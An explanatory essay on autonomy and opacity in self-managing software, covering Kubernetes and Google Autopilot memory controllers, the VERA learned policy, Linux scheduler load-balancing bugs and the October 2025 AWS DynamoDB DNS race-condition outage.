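# Autonomy and opacity in software systems that act without continuous human oversight

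## What do autonomy and opacity mean in software?

Software is autonomous to the degree that it acts without a person approving each step. This is ordinary: every laptop has a scheduler, a program that decides which task runs, when, and on which processor, many times a second with nobody watching. Data centres depend on programs that assign jobs to machines and adjust their own settings as the load changes. More recently, people have begun giving work to AI agents, in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools such as a web browser, and reading the results. Autonomy here does not imply consciousness or free will, and "decide" means only that a program settled on one outcome when others were possible.

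Opacity is any barrier that keeps a given person from knowing how or why a system reached a decision. The designer who builds a system, the operator who runs it, the user who delegates work to it, and the person affected by its decisions may differ in how well they understand the same decision. Autonomy and opacity often occur together, but either can occur alone, even in a small everyday decision.

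### Deciding how much memory a program gets

A program needs working memory while it runs. On a shared machine, a program given too little memory can be killed, and one given too much leaves memory idle that other programs could have used.

The simplest solution is a fixed rule. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, a person can write a memory limit into a settings file. An example in *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* sets it at 128 mebibytes, about 134 million bytes. If the program exceeds the limit, the kernel, the core of the operating system, may terminate it, but only once the kernel detects that memory is running short. A specification is what people state in advance about what a system should do, as rules, goals, limits or tests. Here it includes the exact limit, but not whether or when the program will reach it, or whether the kernel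 will act at that moment.

A limit can also adjust itself. The tool that Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* describes measures a program's past use, computes a recommendation and, if its settings allow, applies it. This is adaptive tuning: a system changes its own settings in response to what it measures. By default, according to Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, the tool looks at eight days of readings, finds the level that memory use stayed under 90% of the time, and adds a margin of 15%. A program that stayed under 200 megabytes for nine-tenths of that period would get a recommendation of 230. People still choose the formula, and they can set a floor and a ceiling that no recommendation may cross. They no longer choose the number, which depends on what the program happens to have done. (Google sizes many of its own jobs in a similar way, with a system that Rzadca, Findeisen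 and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe.)

VERA itself, which Pramono and colleagues built for scientific and data-analysis jobs, uses a learned policy. A policy is a rule that maps each situation a system observes to an action, and a learned policy gets that rule from training. VERA takes 14 readings, among them current memory use, its recent trend and the processor's activity, and turns them into a single number *a* between −1 and +1. The new limit is then

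new limit = current limit × (1 + 0.10 × *a*)

subject to a floor of 64 megabytes and a ceiling of twice the limit that the operator first set. The designers fixed everything in this formula except *a*. That comes from a small neural network, whose internal numbers training adjusted so as to increase a reward, the score that stands in for what the designers want. VERA's reward has six parts. It favours a limit that the program fills to about 87%, and it imposes a penalty of between 2 and 4 points when use exceeds the limit. Nobody wrote down which readings should produce which value of *a*.

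The designers also couldn't predict the effects of their own specification without testing it. They trained four versions of the policy that differed only in the penalty for cutting memory while a job is still starting up, and compared them across 100 runs each. The policy recovered 31.6% of the spare memory with the mildest penalty and 9.6% with the harshest.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

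How a system reaches a decision is separate from how far a person must approve it, so the order in which these methods were just described does not rank them from least to most autonomous. The kernel enforces the fixed limit without anyone's approval. The self-adjusting tool has a mode called "Off", in which it only stores its recommendations for a person to read. In another mode it sets memory only when a program starts, and in others it changes programs that are already running, sometimes by restarting them. VERA, by far the most elaborate of the three, had no autonomy in its published test. It computed a new limit every five seconds, and the researchers logged each one without applying it.

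Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same distinction for AI agents. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. They distinguish it from capability, how well the agent performs on tests, and from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends in practice on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unattended all day has little agency and considerable autonomy. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user collaborates, then advises, then only approves. At the highest, the user observes.

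*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists other scales that grade the agent's task performance or its role, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A scale based on the user's role has the advantage of also fitting software without a language model. For example, the autoscaler leaves every change to a person in "Off" mode and makes changes itself in its automatic modes while the person watches.

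### Where opacity comes from

Most discussions of opacity start from Jenna Burrell's 2016 account, which distinguishes three forms. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) relabelled them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic.

Opacity is intentional when someone knows how a system works and keeps that secret from the people it affects. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the German agency SCHUFA's credit-scoring formula, which outsiders tried to reconstruct by reverse engineering.

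A system has illiterate opacity when the person looking at it lacks the technical skill to understand it. In a Kubernetes settings file, for example, a memory request of "400M" means 400 megabytes, while "400m" means 0.4 bytes. An engineer who knows the notation spots a mistaken "400m" at once, but anyone else can read the same file and think the value looks sensible.

Intrinsic opacity comes from the scale and workings of machine learning, and it can prevent even a skilled person with full access from understanding a system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that a large model has too many internal connections for anyone to check, and that its makers may replace it before a full review could finish. Small models can be opaque too. The simplest version of VERA's policy network has about 1,600 adjustable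 numbers, based on its published dimensions, but someone who read them all would still not learn the reason for any particular cut in memory. Wood and Rebera accept that some small models may be transparent, so this form of opacity also comes in degrees.

Mann and colleagues extended the list to eight sources of opacity in three groups. Architectural sources lie in the system's structure, analytical sources in what the person examining it lacks, and socio-technical sources in how people organise the work around it.

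| Group | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | A network with millions of parameters, or old code full of makeshift repairs |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | An image classifier that responds to patterns with no meaning for people |
| Analytical | Missing skills and background knowledge | A user who cannot read code |
| Analytical | Missing tools | A network for which nobody has built a means of inspection |
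| Analytical | Lacking resources | An analysis that would cost too much computing time |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | A programmer who relies on others' code without the expertise to judge it |
| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Business software in COBOL, a language of the 1950s whose programmers are retiring |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | A company that keeps its scoring formula secret |

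Burrell's secrecy and illiteracy reappear here almost unchanged, and her third form roughly covers the two architectural sources. The additions matter because most of them can arise without machine learning. An office whose payroll system runs on forty-year-old COBOL may understand it less well than Pramono and colleagues understand VERA. Complexity can make conventional software opaque too. A race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the accidental timing of processes that run at once, can baffle even the people who wrote the program.

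Mann and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not sharp, since complexity counts as architectural if one attributes it to the system and analytical if one attributes it to the limits of the human mind. For diagnosis, they suggest asking first whether someone is concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts understand it. If the experts do, the remedy is to improve everyone else's skills and tools. Practitioners had yet to test this proposal, but it has the merit of establishing who cannot see how the system works, and why, before anyone tries a technical fix.

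Suppose the autoscaler lowers a program's allowance overnight and the kernel kills the program in the morning. The designer of the autoscaler can use the formula to explain the cut, and the operator can look up the stored recommendation. The user who submitted the program may see only that it stopped, and a customer waiting for the result may not know that software decided anything. But the user may be the only one who knows that the morning's data file was ten times the usual size. Opacity therefore depends partly on the observer, but it also depends on the system. Mann and colleagues hold that a deep neural network is more opaque than a set of hand-written rules, whoever is looking.

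Timing also limits what even the designers can know about a system's behavior. Engineers distinguish design time, when people build and test a system, from run time, when it operates. At design time, the designers do not yet know the situations the system will face. Someone who sets a fixed memory limit knows the number but not the size of the files people will load. The autoscaler's designers know the formula but not the number it will produce. VERA's designers know the reward and the bounds, but neither the number nor a readable rule for obtaining it. The situations become known at run time, when the designers are no longer there to respond. A human driver can judge the road as it is, whereas a driverless car depends on choices engineers made beforehand about roads they could only partly imagine. Testing reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, and there are formal limits on how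 much anyone can predict about a program.

Wood and Rebera describe a more extreme possibility, a system allowed to rewrite its own program as it runs, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code was active. They count this as opacity "in principle". That label seems too strong, since saving a copy of each version would remove much of the uncertainty.

### Does autonomy make opacity worse?

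Wood and Rebera argue that autonomy removes the person who might have caught an error that nobody could foresee because the system was opaque. They imagine security staff who use an opaque system to pick out possible threats. When it flags an unarmed person, someone reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same recognition software were part of a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, the same mistake could kill, perhaps beyond radio range, where nobody could call the weapon off.

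The argument depends heavily on the person reviewing the video. That person doesn't need to understand the software to succeed, but does need independent evidence to compare with its output, time to make the comparison, and the ability to withhold the next step. If any of these three is missing, the human safeguard fails even though a human is still present. Wood and Rebera concede this later in the same paper, noting that nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and that people may understand a system too poorly, or trust it too readily, to step in.

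*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes epistemic access as knowledge of the system, its present state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Opacity can undermine that access even when a person approves every step. In that case, making the system autonomous removes less protection than the argument implies.

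In the memory example, VERA would make a decision every five seconds, or 17,280 a day for a single program, and no operator could consider each of them. An opaque system can still make fewer mistakes than one whose formula fits in a sentence, such as the autoscaler. Over the same 100 recorded runs, the autoscaler's recommendation would have been too low in 30, and each version of VERA's limit would have been too low in at most one. Neither system's limits took effect, and the comparison somewhat favors VERA because many of these jobs had no history for the autoscaler to use.

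Another part of Wood and Rebera's argument holds up better because it does not depend on anyone monitoring the system. If users cannot tell what mistakes a system might make, they cannot set sensible limits on its use beforehand. How serious this is depends on the kind of harm. A minimum and a maximum can constrain a memory policy whether or not anyone understands it, because the danger depends on one measurable quantity, but no comparable quantity distinguishes an armed person from an unarmed one.

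People can also remain involved without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its programming agent. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. This looks like looser supervision, though an interruption helps only if the user notices the problem in time.

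When nobody can catch an error as it happens, people have to look for it before or after the system acts, and the terms for doing so are easy to confuse. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out from a system's code or internal workings why it acts as it does. An explanation is an account of why a system made a decision, and it is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the decision rather than a merely plausible reason. A trace is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and caused. An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders. Auditors with black-box access see only inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access can examine the code, the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activity. A log of VERA's readings and limits would be a trace. It could show that the limit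 fell at 10:04 and what the 14 readings were at that moment, without showing why the network turned those readings into a cut.

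## How does a scheduler reach outcomes that nobody chose?

People cannot read VERA's policy, which is not very surprising because training produced it. But programmers wrote every line of the scheduler in Linux, an operating system common on servers, and anyone can download the code. The scheduler followed that code, yet for years it left parts of some large machines idle while work was waiting. In October 2025, a system at Amazon following equally plain rules deleted the network address of one of the company's main databases.

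### Sharing one core

A modern processor contains several cores, and in the simplest case each core runs one thread at a time. A thread is a single sequence of instructions. A small program may have one thread, and a large program may have dozens. When there are more threads than cores, the scheduler has to divide the cores' time among the threads. From 2007 Linux did this with the Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS). *The Linux Scheduler* (Lozi, Lepers and colleagues, 2016) describes how CFS works.

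CFS gives each thread a weight that reflects its priority. It then takes a fixed interval, during which every thread must run at least once, and divides it in proportion to the weights. Each thread's portion is its time slice. Suppose the interval is 12 milliseconds and two threads have weights of 2 and 1. The first gets 8 milliseconds and the second gets 4. To keep track of which thread is owed time, CFS computes

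virtual runtime = time run ÷ weight

After one slice each, the heavier thread has a virtual runtime of 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and the lighter thread has 4 ÷ 1 = 4, so they are equal. The scheduler always runs the thread with the smallest virtual runtime next. A text editor that spends most of its time waiting for a key has run very little, so it can go ahead of a long calculation when someone types.

Linux replaced CFS with EEVDF, short for "earliest eligible virtual deadline first", in version 6.6, released in 2023. In *An EEVDF CPU scheduler for Linux*, Corbet (2023) explains that EEVDF compares the time each thread should have had with the time it got. A thread that has had more than its share must wait. Among the rest, the one with the earliest deadline runs first, and a thread with a short time slice gets an early deadline.

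The official descriptions have not always kept up with the code. The Linux kernel documentation describes CFS as having "no heuristics whatsoever" (heuristics are rules of thumb), but Corbet presented EEVDF as a way to rely less on fragile ones. As late as July 2026, Zhan (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/scheduler* proposed a note warning readers that parts of the CFS document no longer matched what Linux does. Anyone relying on the document would have had the wrong rule for which thread runs next.

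EEVDF changed how a core picks its next thread. Linux still keeps a separate queue of threads for each core and moves threads between queues, and CFS's problems arose in moving them.

### From one core to sixty-four

Separate queues make switching fast because each core can pick its next thread from its own queue without coordinating with the others. But the queues can become uneven, so that one core has ten threads waiting and another has none. Linux therefore runs a load-balancing routine every few milliseconds to move threads from busy queues to less busy ones.

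This requires a measure of how busy a queue is, and the obvious measures all fail somewhere. Counting threads ignores priority. Adding up weights works better, but a high-priority thread that spends half its time asleep then seems to fill a core that is often free. CFS therefore combined a thread's weight with the share of a core that it actually used. That still favoured programs with many threads over programs with few, so from version 2.6.38 Linux also divided each thread's load by the number of threads in its group. By default, everything a user starts from one terminal or remote connection forms one group. In simplified form,

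load of a thread = weight × share of a core used ÷ threads in its group

Balancing also takes a lot of work on a large machine, because the scheduler has to look through dozens of queues and alter data that other cores are using. Linux reduces this work by balancing in levels, first between pairs of cores, then within a node (a set of neighbouring cores that share a fast memory called a cache), and then between nodes. When balancing between nodes, it compares one average per node instead of looking at every core.

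### The Group Imbalance bug

Lozi and colleagues noticed the consequences on a 64-core server with eight nodes of eight cores each. The server was compiling the Linux kernel with 64 threads and running two single-threaded statistical jobs in the language R. Each of the three jobs came from a separate remote connection, so Linux put each in its own group. Each R thread was alone in its group and had a load of 1, while each compilation thread had a load of about 1/64.

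Every core on the two nodes that held the R threads had one thread or none, while many cores on the other six nodes had two. The table simplifies this to one node of each kind.

| | Node with an R thread | Node with compilation threads |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | One core runs 1, seven cores run none | Every core has 2 |
| Load of each core | 1 on one core, 0 on seven | 2 × 1/64 ≈ 0.03 |
| Average load | 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 | 0.03 |
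| Lowest load on any core | 0 | 0.03 |

An idle core in the R thread's node should take one of the waiting compilation threads. But it takes threads from another node only if that node's average load is higher than its own node's, and 0.03 is lower than 0.125. The single R thread raises the average enough to conceal seven idle cores. On these figures, every core in the other node would need more than eight threads before the idle cores took any. (On the real machine the two averages were roughly equal, which had the same effect.)

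Neither rule would have caused this alone. If the scheduler did not divide load by group size, the compilation node's average load would be 2, and the idle cores would immediately take work from it. If the scheduler divided load but did not average it, an idle core with a load of 0 would find a core with a load of 0.03 and take a thread from it. Programmers had added the first rule for fairness and the second for speed.

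Lozi and colleagues' fix compares the lowest load in each node instead of the average. If one node's lowest load is below another's, the first node should take work from the second. The table meets this condition, with lowest loads of 0 and 0.03. Finding the lowest load takes no more computing than finding the average. With the change, the compilation finished in 13% less time and the R jobs took as long as before, so leaving cores idle had not benefited either workload.

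Much larger losses were possible. In a test that combined four R jobs with a 60-thread scientific program called lu, lu ran 13 times faster after the repair. Its threads often wait for one another. When two of them share a core, one can use up its whole time slice waiting for a result that the other cannot produce until it runs.

### Three more ways to leave a core idle

Group Imbalance was one of four bugs the researchers found, all of which left cores idle while threads waited. They reported that typical workloads lost 13 to 24% of their performance and that one corner case ran 138 times slower. The bug behind the 138-fold slowdown was the easiest to explain. While tidying the code, developers had dropped a call to one function. After that, if anyone switched a core off and on again, Linux stopped moving threads between nodes. The program lu then took 2,196 seconds instead of 16.

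Another bug affected programs that an administrator had confined to two particular nodes. Linux grouped nodes based on the position of the machine's first core, which on this server put both nodes in both of the groups being compared. The groups' averages were therefore the same however unevenly the threads were spread, and lu ran 27 times slower than it should have.

The remaining bug, Overload-on-Wakeup, depended on timing. When one thread wakes another, Linux tries to keep both on the same node so that they can share data through the cache. Lozi and colleagues observed the bug in a commercial database running 64 threads, one for each core. Occasionally, a background task lasting less than a millisecond, such as writing a log entry, ran on a core that a database thread was using. If the balancing routine ran at that moment, it measured the node as overloaded and might move the database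 thread to another node. The background task ended, but the other node stayed overloaded because its threads kept waking up there after they slept. How soon the machine recovered depended on which idle core happened to run the next round of balancing. Fixing this bug and Group Imbalance together cut the time for the most affected database query from 55.9 seconds to 43.3.

### Finding a fault that raises no alarm

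None of these bugs crashed anything. In the database test, cores were idle for a few hundred milliseconds at a time, and which cores were idle kept changing. The usual monitoring programs did not detect these idle periods because they summarise activity over longer intervals. Performance tests did not detect Group Imbalance because testers normally run one program at a time on a dedicated machine to avoid interference, and this bug appears only when several programs with different numbers of threads run together. Developers who reviewed the code also missed the bugs. The researchers became suspicious only because a database they were measuring for another project was inexplicably slow.

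They then built two tools. The first checks an invariant, a condition that should always hold. In this case, no core should sit idle while another has a waiting thread that the idle core could take. Brief violations are normal, because when a thread finishes, its core is free until the next round of balancing. The checker runs once a second and monitors any violation it finds for another 100 milliseconds. If the scheduler hasn't corrected the violation by then, the checker records 20 milliseconds of detailed activity. The routine checks reduce the machine's performance by less than 0.5%. Detailed recording reduces it by about 7%, so it stays off unless a violation persists.

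The second tool charts a trace of every change in the length and load of every queue, and of which cores the scheduler considered each time it looked for work or for a place to put a thread. The database produced about 186,000 such events a second. On a chart of the 64 cores over time, two nodes appeared almost blank while the rest were crowded. A second chart, of load, showed one very dark line in each of those two nodes. Those lines were the R threads, and they led the researchers to the averages.

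The checker found violations because someone had written down what the scheduler as a whole should achieve. The code contained rules for weights, groups and levels, but nothing in it tested whether those rules together kept the cores busy.

### How much did it matter?

Peter Zijlstra, who maintains the Linux scheduler, called the condition itself debatable. In an email to the kernel developers' mailing list, Zijlstra (2016) argued that checking every core takes a lot of work, and that finding a thread to run can take longer than the idle time it would save. He agreed that leaving cores idle for seconds was undesirable, but he rejected the researchers' patches and pointed out that machines like theirs are fairly rare. Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Netflix, tried the patches on machines with one or two nodes. Gregg (2016) found no improvement, and though he thought the bugs were real, he doubted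 that typical workloads were losing 13 to 24%.

Gregg's doubt seems fair. The researchers tested only one unusually large server, and Group Imbalance needs at least two nodes and a particular mix of jobs. But on machines that meet those conditions, it was easy to reproduce. In *Group Imbalance bug*, Hladky (2017) started two busy single-threaded jobs and the program lu from three separate connections to a four-node server, and lu took 846 seconds. With the same jobs started from one connection, it took 114 seconds. A user would have had little reason to suspect that the number of open connections mattered.

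In a redesign of the balancing routine, Guittot (2019), in *[PATCH v4 04/11] sched/fair*, eventually conceded the main point, that the old method could leave processors idle because the load was "somewhat balanced". His version counts idle cores and threads whenever there is spare capacity, and compares average loads only when a group of cores is overloaded. Hladky later closed his report, noting that version 5.5 had fixed the bug.

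Developers still add new rules. In June 2026, Molnar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Scheduler updates for v7.2*, submitted changes that include a large series intended to keep threads that share data near the same cache, which was also the aim behind Overload-on-Wakeup. The series makes exceptions for programs with a single thread, very many threads or heavy memory use, and it includes a fix for a race condition that could occur while Linux rebuilds its map of the cores.

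### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Group Imbalance appeared whenever certain jobs ran together. A race condition is harder to find, because the same programs doing the same work may run correctly for years until two steps happen in an unlucky order. A race condition started the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies.

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use. To reach it, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System, or DNS, which returns a numerical address. Each address belongs to a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. They change constantly as Amazon adds servers or equipment fails, so software keeps them up to date.

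AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Enactors carry out the plans by changing the DNS records. Three Enactors work independently in separate data centres so that the records stay current even if one or two fail.

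Three rules governed the Enactors. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked that it was newer than the last one applied. If another Enactor was busy with the same name, it waited and tried again. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than its own. On the night of October 19 these rules produced the following sequence, in which the plan numbers are invented for illustration:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and begins working through the list of names.
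2. A runs into unusually long delays and has to retry several names. Meanwhile the Planner produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 130 and quickly applies it to every name.
4. B starts its clean-up, which looks for plans much older than 130.
5. At the same moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaces plan 130 with plan 100. The check that should have prevented this took place at the start, and its result is now out of date.
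6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now the live plan, so every address for the main name disappears with it.
7. With the live plan missing, no Enactor can apply another one. People have to repair the record by hand.

If A had reached the main name a little earlier, B would have overwritten the old plan on its way through. If A had reached it a little later, the old plan would already have been gone. AWS does not explain what delayed A. Nor did the failure look like one to a program querying DNS. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, provides a machine-made transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, who pointed out that a lookup during the outage succeeded without any error and returned no addresses. (The transcript's summary speaks of a race between three Enactors, but AWS's own account needs only two.)

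Howard's talk also explains why the Enactors could get so far out of sync. Each name had its own lock, so only one Enactor could change a given name at a time, but different Enactors could change different names at once. The team had considered a single lock for all the names and decided against it because they thought simple systems are more resilient. They also ran three Enactors as a precaution, since the failure of a single Enactor would have stopped all updates. A single Enactor, however, would have had no other Enactor to race with.

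A model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events, can search for such sequences. Younas (2025) used one to reproduce the race in a simplified model of the Planner and Enactors, based on AWS's account and some assumptions of his own. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) repeats the exercise in another modelling language. Both models were written after the cause was known, an advantage Younas acknowledges. Amazon's engineers had already used model checking on DynamoDB itself. Markus, writing on a mailing list for users of the modelling language TLA+, quoted their statement that it had caught subtle bugs in the way the database copies its data. Another member of the list observed that this did not mean they had checked everything, and this race was in the DNS service. The number of possible orders grows so quickly that engineers have to choose which parts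 of a system to model.

### Why the outage outlasted its cause

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Their work was slower partly because the Enactors gave every record a long machine-generated identifier instead of a name. Howard recalled that this had seemed right because only machines would read the identifiers, but then tired people had to read them in the middle of the night.

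The disruption continued after the records were restored. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, keeps track of its physical servers through leases. A management program checks in with each server every few minutes to keep its lease valid, and a server without a lease cannot accept new virtual machines. These checks relied on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the program tried to renew all the missing leases. There were so many that leases timed out before it could finish establishing them, which added more attempts to the queue and slowed the program further. The retries alone now kept the system from recovering, even though the original fault was gone. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

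Engineers had no established procedure for getting out of this state. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. By then a backlog had built up in the system that tells new virtual machines how to connect to the network. Some of these machines went into service before their connections were ready, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed, and the checking software repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. At 9:36 engineers turned off part of that automation too.

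The disruption lasted more than fourteen hours, until 2:20 p.m., although the DNS fault itself lasted less than three. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) reports that the disruption affected most services in Amazon's most popular region. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards against incorrect plans. It also said it would test how the lease system recovers and limit how much equipment a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

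### Readable rules

Each of the rules behind Group Imbalance and the DNS fault can be stated in a sentence and had a sensible purpose, but the rules caused trouble in combination. Linux's balancing routine averaged loads that another rule had already divided by group size. Amazon's clean-up rule treated old plans as unused, which was correct only as long as no Enactor fell far behind. An engineer could have fully understood either rule without seeing the danger in the other.

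Both systems also relied on a quicker substitute for complete and current information. Linux used one average in place of eight separate loads, and an Enactor checked once at the start instead of before every change. Designers keep making this choice because, as Zijlstra objected, complete and current information takes time to collect, and a scheduler that spent long enough collecting it would waste more time than it saved.

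This is what Mann and colleagues call opacity from complexity, and access to the code removes only part of it. Linux's code is published, so anyone could have done the arithmetic for Group Imbalance, but only after thinking to ask what happens when a user starts a large job and a small one from different connections. Amazon's code is private, so outsiders depend on the company's account. Amazon's engineers could read all the code, and they had knowingly accepted that the Enactors would sometimes disagree for a while. They expected the next plan to correct any disagreement, but an empty record was the one result that no later plan could repair.

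## What happens when software adjusts its own settings?

Amazon's engineers relied on each DNS plan to correct the one before it, and every feedback loop works in a similar way. It measures something, compares the result with a target, changes a setting to narrow the gap, and measures again. The loop does not need to identify what caused the gap, so it responds to a surge of customers in the same way as to a badly written update. This means it can handle events its designers never thought of, but it can also hide a fault that someone should fix.

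Google's Autopilot uses such a loop to decide how many copies of a program to run. The copies, which Google collectively calls a job, do the same work and share the incoming requests. The job's owner sets a target for how much processor time an average copy should use, and Autopilot divides the copies' total use by that target. If the copies together keep 30 processors busy and the target is 0.6 of a processor each, the job needs 50 copies. If the load rises to 36 processors, it needs 60. Because the load may drop and then return an hour later, Autopilot can add copies immediately but wait before removing any. Rzadca and colleagues report that about three-quarters of jobs wait two or three days.

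This loop is a controller with fixed settings: it changes the number of copies, but not the target or the waiting time that the owner set. Other controllers also adjust their own settings, the numbers that determine how they respond, so that in effect a second loop tunes the first. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) calls a controller "self-adaptive" if it can change its own parameters "through an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment".

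### Two ways to set a memory limit

Autopilot has two memory controllers, one with fixed settings and one that adjusts its own. The fixed one gives each reading a weight that halves every 48 hours, so a reading from four days ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. For most large jobs, it then finds a level that covers nearly all of the weighted use. For jobs that cannot tolerate being killed, it uses the recent peak instead. It adds a margin of 10 to 15% to set the limit. The limit changes with the job's behaviour, but the 48-hour half-life is the same for every job. The Kubernetes autoscaler's design is based on this controller.

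The self-adjusting controller starts from the cost of being wrong. Each sample is the most memory that one copy used in five minutes. For every possible limit *L*, the software computes

cost of *L* = (overrun weight × samples above *L*) + (underrun weight × samples below *L*) + a penalty if *L* differs from the current limit

and picks the *L* with the lowest cost. The weights balance the risk of a killed program against the waste of idle memory. The penalty is there because a copy with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine, in which case something has to move.

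Suppose a job has 100 samples: 70 at 2 gigabytes, 20 at 3, 8 at 4 and 2 at 8. The underrun weight is 1, and for now there is no penalty.

| Limit | Samples above | Samples below | Cost with overrun weight 3 | Cost with overrun weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 30 | 0 | 90 + 0 = **90** | 150 + 0 = 150 |
| 3 GB | 10 | 70 | 30 + 70 = 100 | 50 + 70 = 120 |
| 4 GB | 2 | 90 | 6 + 90 = 96 | 10 + 90 = 100 |
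| 8 GB | 0 | 98 | 0 + 98 = 98 | 0 + 98 = **98** |

Raising the overrun weight from 3 to 5 quadruples the limit, from 2 gigabytes to 8. Weights between about 3.2 and 4 select 4 gigabytes, but none selects 3 gigabytes. Few people would guess this from the formula. The rule also counts samples regardless of how far they are from the limit. If the two highest readings had been 80 gigabytes, the sums would be the same, and a weight of 5 would reserve 80 gigabytes instead of 8.

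The penalty for changing a setting makes the result also depend on the previous setting. With an overrun weight of 3 and a penalty of 10, a job that already has 8 gigabytes keeps them, because the total for staying is 98, which is lower than the 90 + 10 = 100 for moving to 2 gigabytes. A job with identical readings that started at 2 gigabytes stays at 2.

In practice Autopilot also smooths the costs, so that old samples fade gradually. How fast they fade and how much margin to add are the settings that it adjusts for itself. It runs many versions of the rule side by side for each job, each with its own rate of fading and its own margin. It keeps a running score of what each version's limits would have cost and uses the version with the best score, after further penalties for switching. It can score the versions it did not use because, once a job's memory use is known, the cost of any limit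 is simple arithmetic. (The exception is when the limit was too low and the program died, since nobody knows how much it would have gone on to use.)

People still choose the weights. Google's engineers test the weights on recordings of past jobs, look at the jobs that did unusually badly, and make those count for more in the next round. Instead of an owner setting a limit, the engineers now specify how much worse one kind of error is than another.

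### Results at Google

Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. On average, the jobs left 75% of their memory limit unused in the month before the switch and 20% in the month after. The reduction in wasted memory equaled the capacity of 1,708 machines. The number of job-days with at least one out-of-memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Tighter limits normally reduce waste but cause more failures, because they are easier to exceed. Both figures improved here, which suggests that owners had given many jobs too much memory and some too little.

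In this observational study, the researchers compared jobs before and after they moved to Autopilot. Nobody assigned jobs to Autopilot at random, because moving a large production job required its owner's consent, and the sample included only jobs that had moved successfully. The move also changed the type of limit. Almost all of these jobs previously had hard limits, under which the system kills a copy as soon as it exceeds its limit. Autopilot uses soft limits, under which the system kills such a copy only if the whole machine is running short of resources.

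A separate sample of 20,000 jobs suggests that soft limits do not explain the whole improvement. Among jobs with limits set by hand, those with soft limits ran without a failure on 97.5% of days, and those with hard limits on 98.7%. Jobs under Autopilot did so on more than 99.5% of days. The comparison is imperfect, since the researchers suspect that owners choose soft limits for their most erratic jobs.

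In the same sample, jobs under the controller with fixed settings left an average of 31% of their memory unused, compared with 23% under the self-adjusting controller. The self-adjusting controller lost individual copies of a job more than six times as often, yet fewer of its job-days involved serious disruption, which the researchers defined by how many of a job's copies failed in a day. It let copies fail mostly where others could take over, as its designers intended.

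### Explaining a limit to its owner

The designers required that Autopilot's limits be explainable to job owners, so they used many simple versions of one rule instead of a single complex model. The version that Autopilot selects gives a rough description of the job. For example, if that version changes its limit slowly, the job's memory use probably fluctuates quickly. The explanation is faithful because anyone who knows the version's settings can repeat the calculation that produced the limit. There is no comparable explanation for owners in VERA's network.

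However, explaining how a memory limit was set may not explain why a job failed. After one team moved its job to Autopilot, the job began running out of memory often, and the team blamed the algorithm. A few weeks later, the team found that its own program occasionally wrote to memory outside the area it was supposed to use. Nobody had noticed the bug while the limits were generous.

Autopilot can also hide a bug. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job with a manually set memory limit whose new version leaked memory, using more and more until copies began to fail at about 17:30. The failures set off an alarm, but an engineer did not raise the limit until 19:30. The researchers think Autopilot would probably have raised it automatically, giving the team more time to find the leak. But the team would also have lost the alarm that alerted it to the problem.

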